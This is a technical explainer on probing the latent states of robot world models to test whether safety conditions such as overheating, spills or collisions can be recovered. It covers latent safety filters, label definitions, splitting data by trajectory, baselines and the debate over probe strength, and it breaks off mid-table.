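# Probing learned latent states to test whether safety predicates are recoverable

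## Safety predicates, latent states and probes

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. It compresses the agent's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into a vector of numbers called the latent state, or latent, and predicts how an action will change that vector. Engineers use world models to plan and to train controllers without running every trial on a real machine. More recently, they have used the latent to check whether an action will lead to a spill or a collision. This check works only if the latent contains the relevant information. If it contains no information about temperature, for example, no calculation on it can tell a warm pan from a burning one. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are small models they train to read a chosen physical quantity out of the latent.

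### How a world model works

Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the parts most world models share. An encoder turns an observation into a latent, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Many designs add a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. Training penalises the difference between that image and the real one, which encourages the encoder to keep the information needed to reconstruct the scene.

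While the robot runs, the encoder computes an encoded latent from each new observation. The model can also predict latents without new observations. It starts from an encoded latent, predicts the next latent under a chosen action, then repeats the step from each prediction with another action. The resulting chain is a rollout, and the predicted latents in it are imagined latents. Planning and safety checks concern actions the robot has not yet taken, so they rely on imagined latents. Errors can build up along the rollout.

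The information a latent can hold also depends on the encoder's input. An early world model by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encoded each image on its own. Recurrent models such as Dreamer combine the current image with a running summary of earlier observations and actions, so their latents can hold quantities that a still image does not show, such as speed. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting the next latent, without reconstructing the image. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study JEPAs in unstable systems.

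### Safety predicates and the latent safety filter

A safety predicate is a condition on the physical state that is true or false at each moment. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must keep the wax at or below 72°C. A safety margin h(x) expresses such a condition as a number that is zero or more when the physical state x is safe and negative when x is unsafe. For the wax, one suitable margin is h(x) = 72 − T, where T is the wax temperature in degrees Celsius.

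A failure state violates the predicate now. A doomed state does not violate it yet, but no available action can prevent the violation. Control theorists find doomed states with a value function, which satisfies the equation

V(x) = min{ h(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) },

where f(x, a) is the state that follows x under action a. The value of a state is therefore the smaller of two numbers, the margin now and the best value that any action can secure for the next step. Written out over time, V(x) is the lowest margin the system will reach if it acts as safely as it can. A state with a non-negative margin and a negative value is doomed.

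A latent safety filter does this calculation in the latent space of a world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier on latents from observations labelled safe or failed, and use its output as the margin. They then use imagined rollouts to learn a value function and a backup policy that picks the action with the highest value. At each step, another controller proposes an action, and the filter predicts the next latent and computes its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action.

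One simulation shows why the filter needs both the classifier and the value function. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it could touch or tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. In a recorded unsafe run, the classifier marked only the final observations as unsafe, at step 28, when the red blocks lay flat. The value function turned negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. Over 50 trials, the controller knocked a block down in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it.

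Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that any assurance from such a filter applies only to the robot's representation of the world. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate the consequence with a simulated car crossing a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. The world model underestimates how far the car travels at each step, so the value function is also wrong, and the existing filters they tested let the car hit an obstacle. This failure came from incorrect dynamics, but a latent state can also lack information that safety depends on, which even perfect dynamics would not fix.

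### Two cars, one latent

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall 20 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². At speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop. At 10 m/s that is 10 m, so the car stops with 10 m to spare. At 20 m/s it is 40 m, so even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall about 1.2 seconds later at roughly 14 m/s. Let the safety margin be the distance to the wall, which becomes negative once the car has driven into it. The margin is 20 m for both cars, so neither is in a failure state yet. The value function, which here equals the distance minus v²/10, is 10 for the slower car and −20 for the faster one, which can no longer avoid the wall.

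Now suppose the encoder keeps only position. A probe on its latent decodes "touching the wall" perfectly, since that depends only on position. It can't decode "can still stop", because both cars produce the same vector and the probe must give the same answer for both. If the two cars turn up equally often, the probe is right half the time at this distance, and a larger probe or more data will not improve on that.

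The fiber of a latent is the set of physical states that the encoder maps to it. The fiber of "20 m from the wall" contains cars at every speed. Cars at up to about 14.1 m/s can stop in time and faster ones cannot, so the fiber contains both safe and doomed states. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that a filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action makes the same decision for every state on a fiber. If those states differ in safety, the decision is wrong for at least one of them. The filter can either let a fast car crash or stop a slow one unnecessarily.

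A proof about a latent state covers every physical state that the encoder maps to it, a set called a fiber. The proof therefore holds for the physical system only if it allows for the least safe reachable state in each fiber. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) uses an encoder that keeps only one of two coordinates to show that, without this allowance, the physical state can become arbitrarily unsafe even when the latent model is exact and every latent signal indicates safety.

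### Three findings to keep apart

To build a probe, a researcher freezes the world model, runs its encoder on recorded observations, and trains a small model to predict a physical quantity from the resulting latents. The probe may be a linear map or a small neural network. The researcher then scores the probe on recordings not used to train it. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a JEPA trained directly from pixels, reports results for both kinds of probe on several physical quantities.

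A good score establishes decodability, meaning that a probe of a stated kind recovers the predicate from the latent on held-out data. Saying that the world model "knows" about the hazard implies two stronger findings, which the score alone does not establish.

A latent is predictively sufficient if it and the planned actions can be used to forecast the predicate's future values as accurately as the whole observation history and those actions can. The position-only latent is not sufficient because it omits the car's speed, which is needed to forecast a crash and can be computed from two successive positions in the history.

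Causal use means that changing the decoded information in the latent changes the model's predictions as a change in the real quantity would change the outcome. For example, an encoder might keep both position and speed while the dynamics model moves every car forward at the same average speed. A probe could easily recover speed from the latent, and a separate forecaster trained on the latent could predict every crash. But if a fast car and a slow car started at the same position, the model's own rollouts would show them stopping at the same spot, and a value function trained on those rollouts would misjudge at least one of them.

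| Contents of the latent | "Touching the wall" decodable now | Latent sufficient to forecast contact | Rollouts respond correctly to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Yes | No | No |
| Position and speed; dynamics ignore speed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Position and speed; dynamics use speed correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A second experiment by Kim and colleagues showed the same separations on a real robot, which tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. Camera images were enough to recognise a spill once the rice was on the plate. Yet in 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model gave more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill less than a 20% probability of causing one. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, as distinct from an estimation gap, in which the observations do not settle whether the predicate holds even now.

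The rice experiment also shows a limit of predictive sufficiency as a standard. The standard compares predictions made from the latent with predictions made from the observation history. If no earlier image showed whether the bottle was full, predictions from the history are poor too, so a latent can match their accuracy and still be a poor basis for safety.

The clearest case on whether a model uses the information a probe can read comes from *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a robot finger pushing objects that look alike but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. A linear probe read drag almost perfectly from one model while objects were gliding, yet that model forecast longer glides as drag increased, the reverse of the physics. The probe read drag much less well from another model, but that model's forecast glides shortened with drag at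 almost exactly the true rate. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that a model's dynamics don't depend on a quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in image models that count objects. Some internal activations affected the model's answer although a linear probe read the count from them poorly, while others gave the count accurately but had no effect on the answer. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) accordingly tests for use by intervening on the latent and then running a rollout.

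### Sensor loss and encoder loss

A probe can fail because the sensor never captured the information (sensor loss), because the encoder dropped information that was in the observation (encoder loss), or because the probe was too weak to extract information that is in the latent. The failure alone does not show which of these happened. Mootz and colleagues describe the difference between sensor loss and encoder loss in terms of fibers. Two physical states that produce the same observation must produce the same latent, whatever the encoder does. A new encoder can therefore undo encoder loss but not sensor loss, which calls for another sensor or a longer history of observations.

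The wax experiment is at least close to a case of sensor loss, since a colour image contains little information about temperature. The filter that Kim and colleagues built on colour images alone failed to lift the pan off the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. When they added an infrared camera, the filter lifted it every time.

Speed is less clear-cut because whether it can be recovered depends on how many images count as one observation. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three world models on simple simulated tasks and expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control with shuffled targets. Position errors were 0–7% in most conditions, and velocity errors were 3–22%. They then retrained two of the models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, to balance a pole on a cart using one input image instead of three. The velocity error rose from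 about 11% and 10% to about 130% in both, worse than the shuffled control. As with the position-only car, the encoder's input did not contain the speed, although the camera could have supplied it.

Encoder loss is harder to notice because the recordings show the hazard. Mootz and colleagues trained a world model on a ball moving through a maze with one block, which was visible in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116. A separate encoder, trained on the same kind of input with only safety labels, led to the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs, which shows that the images contained the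 information. Adding the safety labels to the world model's own training raised the share of pairs its filter got right in both scenes only from zero to 10%. These results come from one environment and one training run of each world model.

Toso and colleagues partly explain why training a JEPA can discard something so relevant. The standard loss favors latents that are easy to predict and that vary enough from one observation to the next. Toso and colleagues prove that in a linear system, an encoder can minimize this loss while dropping every unstable mode, meaning every direction in which a small deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. The stable coordinates can be perfectly predictable by themselves, and nothing in the loss requires the encoder to keep the others. They propose also training the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two latents, which in the linear case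 forces the encoder to keep whatever those actions can influence. Mootz and colleagues trained their maze model this way, but no push on the ball moves the block, so reconstructing the pushes did little to make the encoder keep information about the block.

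## Choosing labels, latents, data splits and baselines

Before fitting a probe, a researcher has to decide what counts as unsafe, which of the model's latent vectors to probe, which recordings to hold out for testing, and which baselines to compare the score with. A poor choice in any of these can produce a high score for a latent that contains no information about the hazard, or a low score for one that contains it.

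### Writing the label

Defining a label requires choosing a measurement and a threshold. For example, "the rice has spilled" doesn't specify whether one grain counts. Kim and colleagues counted a spill once more than five grains were visibly out of the bottle. They counted the wax as overheated when its average brightness in an infrared image passed a set value, equivalent to an average temperature of 72°C. A pan with one scorching spot can therefore be labeled safe, and a probe trained on this label won't learn to detect the spot, even if it is the real danger.

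The label also has to refer to a definite moment. The two cars from the previous section are 20 m from the wall, moving at 10 and 20 m/s. Neither has failed yet, and only the faster one is doomed. If neither driver brakes, both cars fail within two seconds. If the slower driver brakes, that car's "fails within two seconds" label changes, even though its state at 20 m was the same.

Present failure is the easiest of these to label, and the failure classifier in a latent safety filter must recognise it. Failure within k steps can also be read directly from recordings and is suitable for an alarm, but it depends on the behaviour of whoever was controlling the system as well as on the state. The value function has to identify doomed states, which are the hardest to label because a recording shows only where one sequence of actions led.

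For a very simple system, a computer can find exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. Nakamura and colleagues did this on a grid for a simulated car described by three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading. Larger systems need an approximation, so Mootz and colleagues test whether one particular backup policy prevents failure. They simulate the proposed action, then run the backup policy for a fixed number of steps. They label the action hazardous unless the run avoids failure throughout and ends in a set of states where the backup policy stays safe. This label is conservative, because another controller might have avoided failure in some of the cases labelled hazardous. The label also depends on both the state and the action, so the probe needs the action as an input.

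*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) estimates doom by sampling from OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Rogers and colleagues restored saved states from failed simulated episodes, let OpenVLA continue four times from each with some randomness, and counted successes. Their "point of no return" is the earliest tested moment after which the success rate never again exceeds 10%, which with four runs means that none succeeded. With so few runs, a state with a 25% chance of success would still produce four failures about 32% of the time. The time limit also distorts the label. Only 0.2% of continuations succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with 18–23% with 200 left, so Rogers and colleagues excluded late points of no return from their early-warning test. Finally, the label describes what OpenVLA can recover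 from, which may be much less than what is physically recoverable.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) labels a failed episode as failing only from its "failure onset". The onset is whichever comes first, the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which a fixed share of successful episodes had reached the stage that the failed episode never reaches. This rule keeps the uneventful start of a failed episode out of the unsafe class.

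### Where labels come from, and what their errors do

A simulator supplies the physical state at every frame, including quantities no camera could record. Video games can supply similar labels. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) used commented source code to identify which bytes of a game's memory hold the position of the player, the enemies or the ball, and so labelled every frame of 22 games. The paper excluded any variable whose entropy, a measure of how much it varies, was below 0.6. That rule does not carry over to safety, because a predicate violated in 1% of frames has an entropy of about 0.08 bits and would be excluded.

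On a real robot, a second sensor can supply the labels, as the infrared camera did for the wax. It is most useful when it measures something missing from the encoder's input. The rice labels came from the same kind of colour image that the encoder read, which partly explains a high score there, and both the labels and the encoder would miss a grain that rolled out of view. When no instrument measures the hazard, people label it by hand, as Nakamura and colleagues did for images in which a robot had visibly spilled sweets from a bag.

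Label errors limit the score a probe can reach, and for rare failures the limit can be low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 frames are truly unsafe, and the labeller also marks 10 safe frames as unsafe. A probe that recovers the true predicate will agree with 99% of the labels, yet it will appear to miss 10 of the 30 labelled hazards. Consistent errors are harder to notice because the probe can learn them. If a person always marks a spill half a second late, a probe that reports every spill equally late gets a perfect score. Relabelling a sample of frames by a different method gives at least a rough estimate of both kinds of error.

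### Which vector to probe

"The latent" can refer to several vectors in one model. Dreamer keeps a recurrent state, which carries the history, and a stochastic state, which it samples from a set of categories. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed the two joined together, with the category probabilities in place of the sampled categories. This removes random variation from the probe's input, but if a planner receives only the samples, the probe has more information than the planner. For LeWM they used the encoder's output and also tried a probe that reads three consecutive latents. A good score from three latents is weak evidence about a safety check that receives only one.

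A probe's accuracy can vary greatly between layers of the same network. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed DIAMOND, a world model that generates the next game image, for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout. A linear probe reached an R² of 0.81 at the network's narrowest layer but fell as low as −1.45 in the early layers. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse than that. Reporting only the best layer's score would hide this variation from anyone who attached a safety check to a different layer.

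The same problem matters more for safety when latents form a hierarchy. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below, and plans with all of them. In a simulated building with an independently moving distractor, probes recovered the robot's own position at every level, but recovered the distractor's position less well at higher levels. If the distractor were a pedestrian, a probe on the lowest level could succeed even though the long-range plan did not account for the pedestrian.

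The vector to test is therefore the one that the planner or proof will use. In *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), a planner enforces its constraints through a checker trained on latents, so the checker's input needs probing. *ContactGuard* (2026) monitors a robot's grasp using a latent predicted several steps ahead, so it fits its failure probe to predicted latents. Whether a probe fitted to encoded latents still works on predicted ones needs a separate test. Where the filter has its own encoder, as in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, probing the planner's latent would not show which hazards the filter can tell apart.

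### Splitting by trajectory

Neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical, so if a researcher shuffles all the frames and holds out a fifth of them for testing, almost every test frame has a close copy in the training set.

Suppose there are 20 recordings of the wax pan, each 100 frames long, and the wax is too hot throughout ten of them and not in the other ten. The latent holds no information about temperature, only the level of daylight, which differs between recordings and hardly changes within one. For each test frame, the probe finds the training frame with the most similar daylight and copies its label. If the frames are shuffled before being split into training and test sets, that training frame comes from the same recording, so the probe is right every time even though the latent holds no information about temperature. If the researcher instead holds back four whole recordings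 for testing, the closest match comes from a different recording, and the probe is right about half the time.

*The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measures the effect on a network that separates an image into surface colour and shading. The quality score for surface colour was 17.65 decibels with shuffled frames, 17.28 when the test frames came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the inflation because a scene's characters, materials and lighting persist. Overlapping windows cause the same problem in sensor data. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026), windows of 700 readings that start one reading apart share 99.86% of their content. Under a random split, starting the windows 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256,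 though part of that drop came from less training data.

Leakage can also lower a probe's score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) probed a language model on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, the probe gave each test example its partner's label, and accuracy fell to 24%, well below chance. Accuracy was 56% when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split. The paired maze scenes that Mootz and colleagues built would also need to be split this way.

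Some published probes of world models do not split their data by trajectory. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel, drew 4,000 frames from a dataset, fitted a probe to 80% of them and recovered the agent's position in the rest with an R² of 0.998. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) also splits its data by rows, and acknowledges that its probe does not measure generalisation to new episodes. Position is easy to read in such simple scenes, so the scores may well hold under a split by trajectory, but neither experiment shows this. *LeHami* (2026), a study of simulated pendulums, assigns each episode to one part of the data and confirms that no episode number appears in more than one part. Tuning should use the same grouping. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) chooses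 its probe's settings using a further grouped split within the training data, so the test set does not influence them.

Splitting data by whole recording is difficult when failures are rare, because a type of failure may appear in only one recording. Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, found that about 22% of the test frames in a standard medical dataset came from videos also used for training. Four of the 11 classes had only one training video each, so they could not be split by video. Regmi and Jha kept those classes and one other in the training part and validated without them. A robotics team whose spills all come from one recording has the same problem and needs more recordings, because more frames of the same spill will not help. Removing the shared videos from the test set did not lower the score of Regmi and Jha's own network, so overlap does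 not always inflate a result, but it leaves the result open to doubt.

The probe's recordings should also be new to the world model. An encoder may represent the episodes it trained on more cleanly than new ones, and a deployed robot encounters only new ones. Kim and colleagues trained, calibrated and tested their probes on trajectories the encoders had never processed. They had 40 wax trajectories and tested on a tenth of them, so the wax score is based on about four. Rogers and colleagues held back 95 trajectories from their failure predictor, but they had trained the network that supplies its features on all 500. Before the point of no return, those features separated failures from successes better than the raw activations did (0.71 versus 0.65, where 0.5 is chance). The margins of error overlap, and some of the difference may come from the feature network having trained on the held-back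 trajectories.

### Baselines

A probe score means little on its own. Each comparison below rules out one uninteresting explanation for a high score, except the last, which helps explain a low score.

| Baseline | What a clear gap between it and the latent rules out |
|---|---|
| Most common label at each time step | The probe only tracks how long the episode has run |
| Shuffled labels | The probe or its scoring produces good results from any labels |
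| Untrained encoder of the same design | The architecture alone accounts for the score |
| Raw pixels | The probe could have read the quantity directly from the image |
| Proprioception (joint and gripper readings) alone | The robot's own movements give the label away |
| Full physical state | Label noise or a weak probe accounts for the whole shortfall |

The time-step baseline matters because successful episodes often end early. In the OpenVLA data, almost every late frame comes from a failed episode, so a predictor that ignores its input scores well on those frames. Rogers and colleagues' predictor beat this baseline only at early and middle steps.

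Researchers usually shuffle labels frame by frame, which catches programming mistakes but misses leakage. In the daylight example, this brings the probe down to chance even with the faulty split. Exchanging labels between whole recordings exposes the fault, because the probe still scores 100% on labels unrelated to the wax. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* also tests the code by giving the probe a feature that encodes the answer; if the probe still fails, the code is broken.

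Untrained encoders can do surprisingly well. Anand and colleagues scored linear probes by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Guessing the most common value scored 0.14, an untrained network 0.44 and a trained autoencoder 0.40. Their best self-supervised method reached 0.68, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82. In Breakout, Zhang's linear probe read the paddle's position from raw pixels with an R² of 0.999, so its near-perfect score on the world models' latents shows little about what they learned. For the ball, the same probe failed on pixels (−1.31) but reached 0.81 and 0.85 on the latents. Untrained encoders and raw pixels are baselines for testing whether a probe's score is due to training. A safety proof needs the information to be in the latent, regardless of whether training put it there.

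Robot experiments need the proprioception baseline because an arm often moves differently when something goes wrong. *ProTracer* (2026) asked a general video model when a manipulation failure began. Adding the robot's proprioceptive signals raised the share of answers within half a second of the true start from 28% to 48%. Joint angles in a latent could improve a probe's accuracy in a similar way, even if the latent doesn't represent a spilled object.

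A baseline that uses the full physical state shows how much of a shortfall comes from the latent. In Nakamura and colleagues' car simulation, a filter given the true state agreed with the exact solution at an F1 of 0.987, and one working from images reached 0.984, so using the latent lowered F1 by only 0.003. If the filter given the true state had scored 0.90, most of the error would have come from the training method, and a better encoder would have helped little.

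### What a probing report should disclose

- The predicate's threshold, the instrument or person that applied it, and an estimate of the label error.
- Whether the label means present failure, failure within k steps (and under which controller) or doom (and relative to which backup policy).
- The exact vector probed, the number of frames behind it, and whether the planner or proof reads that same vector.
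- The unit of splitting, and the number of separate recordings, safe and unsafe, in each part.
- Any overlap between the probe's recordings and those used to train the world model or tune the probe.
- The score of every baseline on the same test recordings, including those that came close to the latent.

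## Fitting linear and nonlinear probes

After choosing labels, latents and held-out recordings, the researcher has to decide what kind of probe to fit. A linear probe can fail to recover a quantity from a latent even when a small neural network recovers it accurately, and researchers disagree about which result describes the latent.

### Three probes and their loss functions

Each frame i has a latent zᵢ, a label yᵢ (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe) and a safety margin hᵢ. The researcher first rescales each coordinate of the latent to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training recordings. Otherwise the penalties below would most affect coordinates with small values, because those need large weights to have any effect.

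A logistic probe estimates the probability that a frame is unsafe:

p(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b))),

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ yᵢ log p(zᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(zᵢ)) ] + λ‖w‖².

The sum is the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss on an unsafe frame is 0.1 if the probe assigns a 90% probability to the frame being unsafe, and 4.6 if it assigns 1%. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training frames.

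A ridge probe predicts the margin itself. It computes ĥ(z) = w·z + b and minimises

Σ (hᵢ − ĥ(zᵢ))² + α‖w‖².

A probe can also be trained to predict each frame's safety margin, and a frame counts as unsafe if its predicted margin is negative. This probe learns from how far each frame is from the limit, but it needs a measured margin, such as the number of degrees below a temperature limit, while the logistic probe needs only a safe-or-unsafe label.

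A small neural-network probe replaces w·z + b with v·max(0, Wz + c) + b. Each row of W and the matching entry of c define a hidden unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and v weights and sums the units' outputs. Either loss works with this probe. Researchers constrain the network by using few hidden units, penalising its weights, or stopping training when the loss on separate validation recordings stops falling. They also use these recordings to choose λ and α, for instance from the powers of ten between 0.001 and 1,000.

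Suppose the latent now stores distance and speed as two separate coordinates. A car d metres from the wall can stop if its speed is below √(10d), which is 10 m/s at 10 m and 20 m/s at 40 m. A linear probe can't match this curve because its boundary is a straight line. A line through the correct limits at 0 m and 40 m allows only 5 m/s at 10 m, so the probe flags some cars that could stop. A line tangent to the curve at 10 m allows 25 m/s at 40 m, so the probe labels some cars safe that will crash. A network with a few hidden units can fit the curve closely from the same two coordinates.

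### Data-size curves

To check whether the probe had enough examples, the researcher refits it on growing shares of the training recordings, say 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and plots the held-out score for each. Each share should consist of whole recordings, as the training and test sets do. If the curve is still rising at 100%, a poor final score is weak evidence that the predicate can't be recovered. If it has levelled off, more data of the same kind probably won't help that probe.

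The learning curves of two latents can also cross, so which one looks better depends on how much data the researcher has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) shows that held-out accuracy has this weakness, and proposes fixing a tolerable loss in advance and counting the examples a probe needs to reach it. If the probe never reaches that loss, the result is "not enough data to judge", which is often the right conclusion for a hazard that appears in six recordings.

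### The dispute over probe strength

The dispute began with language models, whose internal word vectors researchers probe for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a high probe score shows that the vectors encode parts of speech or only that the probe has learned to assign them. They noted that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input.

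They therefore built a control task that assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On vectors from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with real-task accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, a popular method that randomly disables units during training, did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for interpreting a probe's accuracy.

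A control task for a robot needs inputs that recur, as words do in text, so that a probe can memorize random labels for them. One could divide the robot's table into 100 squares and randomly label each one "safe" or "unsafe". Because the same squares come up again, a probe can learn their labels and predict them correctly in new recordings, which it couldn't do if the labels were shuffled frame by frame. If a neural-network probe scores 95% on the random squares, its 97% on real spills may come from remembering where spills used to happen. A probe that relied on this would fail if spills started happening elsewhere, for example because someone moved the bowl.

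Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also count the effort behind a score, but they do not limit the probe by hand. They imagine a sender who must transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the latents. The better the latents predict the labels, the fewer bits this takes. In their "online" version the sender transmits the first t₁ labels at full price, both sides fit a probe to them, and the sender uses that probe to compress the next block. They refit after every block. For K possible labels and S − 1 refits, the total is

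L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their latents), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to everything sent so far.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them unsafe. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each of the remaining 900 takes 0.15 bits, and the total is about 237. If a probe on a second latent stays at chance until it has seen 500 labels and then reaches 0.9, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end equally accurate, but the second latent holds the predicate in a form that is harder to learn. The baseline for comparison is lower when hazards are rare. If 1% of frames are unsafe, the base rate alone compresses 1,000 labels to about 81 bits, so a probe that needed 100 would do worse than the base rate.

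Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on ELMo's lowest layer, where real parts of speech should be easier to recover than the labels of a control task. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the designs, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. One network probe, for example, scored higher on the control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones.

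Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that learning the task and finding the information are the same thing when the goal is to measure how much information a representation holds about a label. A probe's expected cross-entropy is never lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the representation is known, so the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which they consider a legitimate part of knowing a language.

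Another weakness of control tasks is that accuracy on random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe, whereas the method assumes it depends on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later repeated a control task on a language model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe tested. In the robot example, a latent that stores position very precisely would make the random squares easy to memorise and lower the selectivity of any probe fitted to it.

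Pimentel and colleagues concede that how easily a probe can extract information is a real question, but they do not know how to define ease of extraction. For a safety test, engineers can define it practically because they know which read-out they will install.

### Choosing a probe for a safety test

A monitor consists of the latent and a read-out, and the robot's safety depends on both. If the engineers plan to use a linear read-out, the linear probe's score is the relevant one, and a network's better score matters only if they install the network. A linear read-out makes a proof easier because it divides the latent space with one flat boundary. It also has less capacity to memorise places, so Hewitt and Liang's concern about probes that memorise is relevant to the choice of read-out.

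Concluding that a latent state lacks information requires the strongest probe available. A team may buy a sensor or retrain an encoder because of that conclusion, and a linear probe's failure is not enough to justify either. For this purpose, Pimentel and colleagues are right that restricting the probe only worsens the estimate of how much information is present.

A strong probe can succeed by using information that is too fragile to survive a rollout. Suppose an encoder stores speed as a variation of one part in a million in some coordinate. A large network might find it in encoded latents, but a small prediction error in a rollout would obscure it. It makes sense to report the simplest probe that meets the target alongside the best probe found, since a wide gap between them warns that the information may be fragile.

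### IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang fitted linear and nonlinear probes to the world models DIAMOND and IRIS on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. Using 10,000 frames from each game, Zhang fitted a ridge probe (α = 1) and a network with two hidden layers to every layer of both models, then scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation. The table gives R² in Breakout at the best layer for each quantity.

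| Quantity | IRIS, linear | IRIS, network | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The paddle's scores, which probes on raw pixels matched, are little evidence of whether danger is recoverable. A player fails in Breakout when the ball drops past the paddle, which depends on the ball's height, and no probe explained more than 63% of the variance in that height. In Pong, where no bricks complicate the task, the linear probes recovered the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95 from both models.

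Zhang calls the gaps between linear and network probes small and concludes that the representations are approximately linear. That seems generous for the ball's horizontal position, where the network probe raises R² from 0.81 to 0.91, removing more than half of the variance the linear probe leaves unexplained. Zhang also calls the gap "selectivity", a term Hewitt and Liang use for an unrelated measure.

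At one layer of DIAMOND's decoder, the linear probe predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of −0.27, while the nonlinear probe reached 0.91. Zhang attributes this gap to skip connections, which carry detail from early layers directly to late ones and mix it in nonlinearly. A researcher with only a linear probe would have concluded that this layer no longer encoded the ball's position. In Pong, the linear probe recovered the ball's position from the same layer with an R² of 0.95, so linear probes do not fail at this layer in every game.

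### The Push-T table

Papers on JEPA world models now commonly include a probing table for Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. *LeWorldModel* published one for its model, LeWM, and explained the probes much as above, with the linear probe testing whether information is directly accessible and the network testing whether it is present but entangled with other things. One successor, *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026), trains the model to predict several steps ahead at once. Another, *QQWorld* (Yu, Hu and Xu, 2026), changes the loss term that keeps the latents spread out, and retrains LeWM for comparison. The table shows mean squared errors, so lower is better.

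| Quantity and probe | LeWM, original | Fast-LeWM | LeWM, retrained | QQWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
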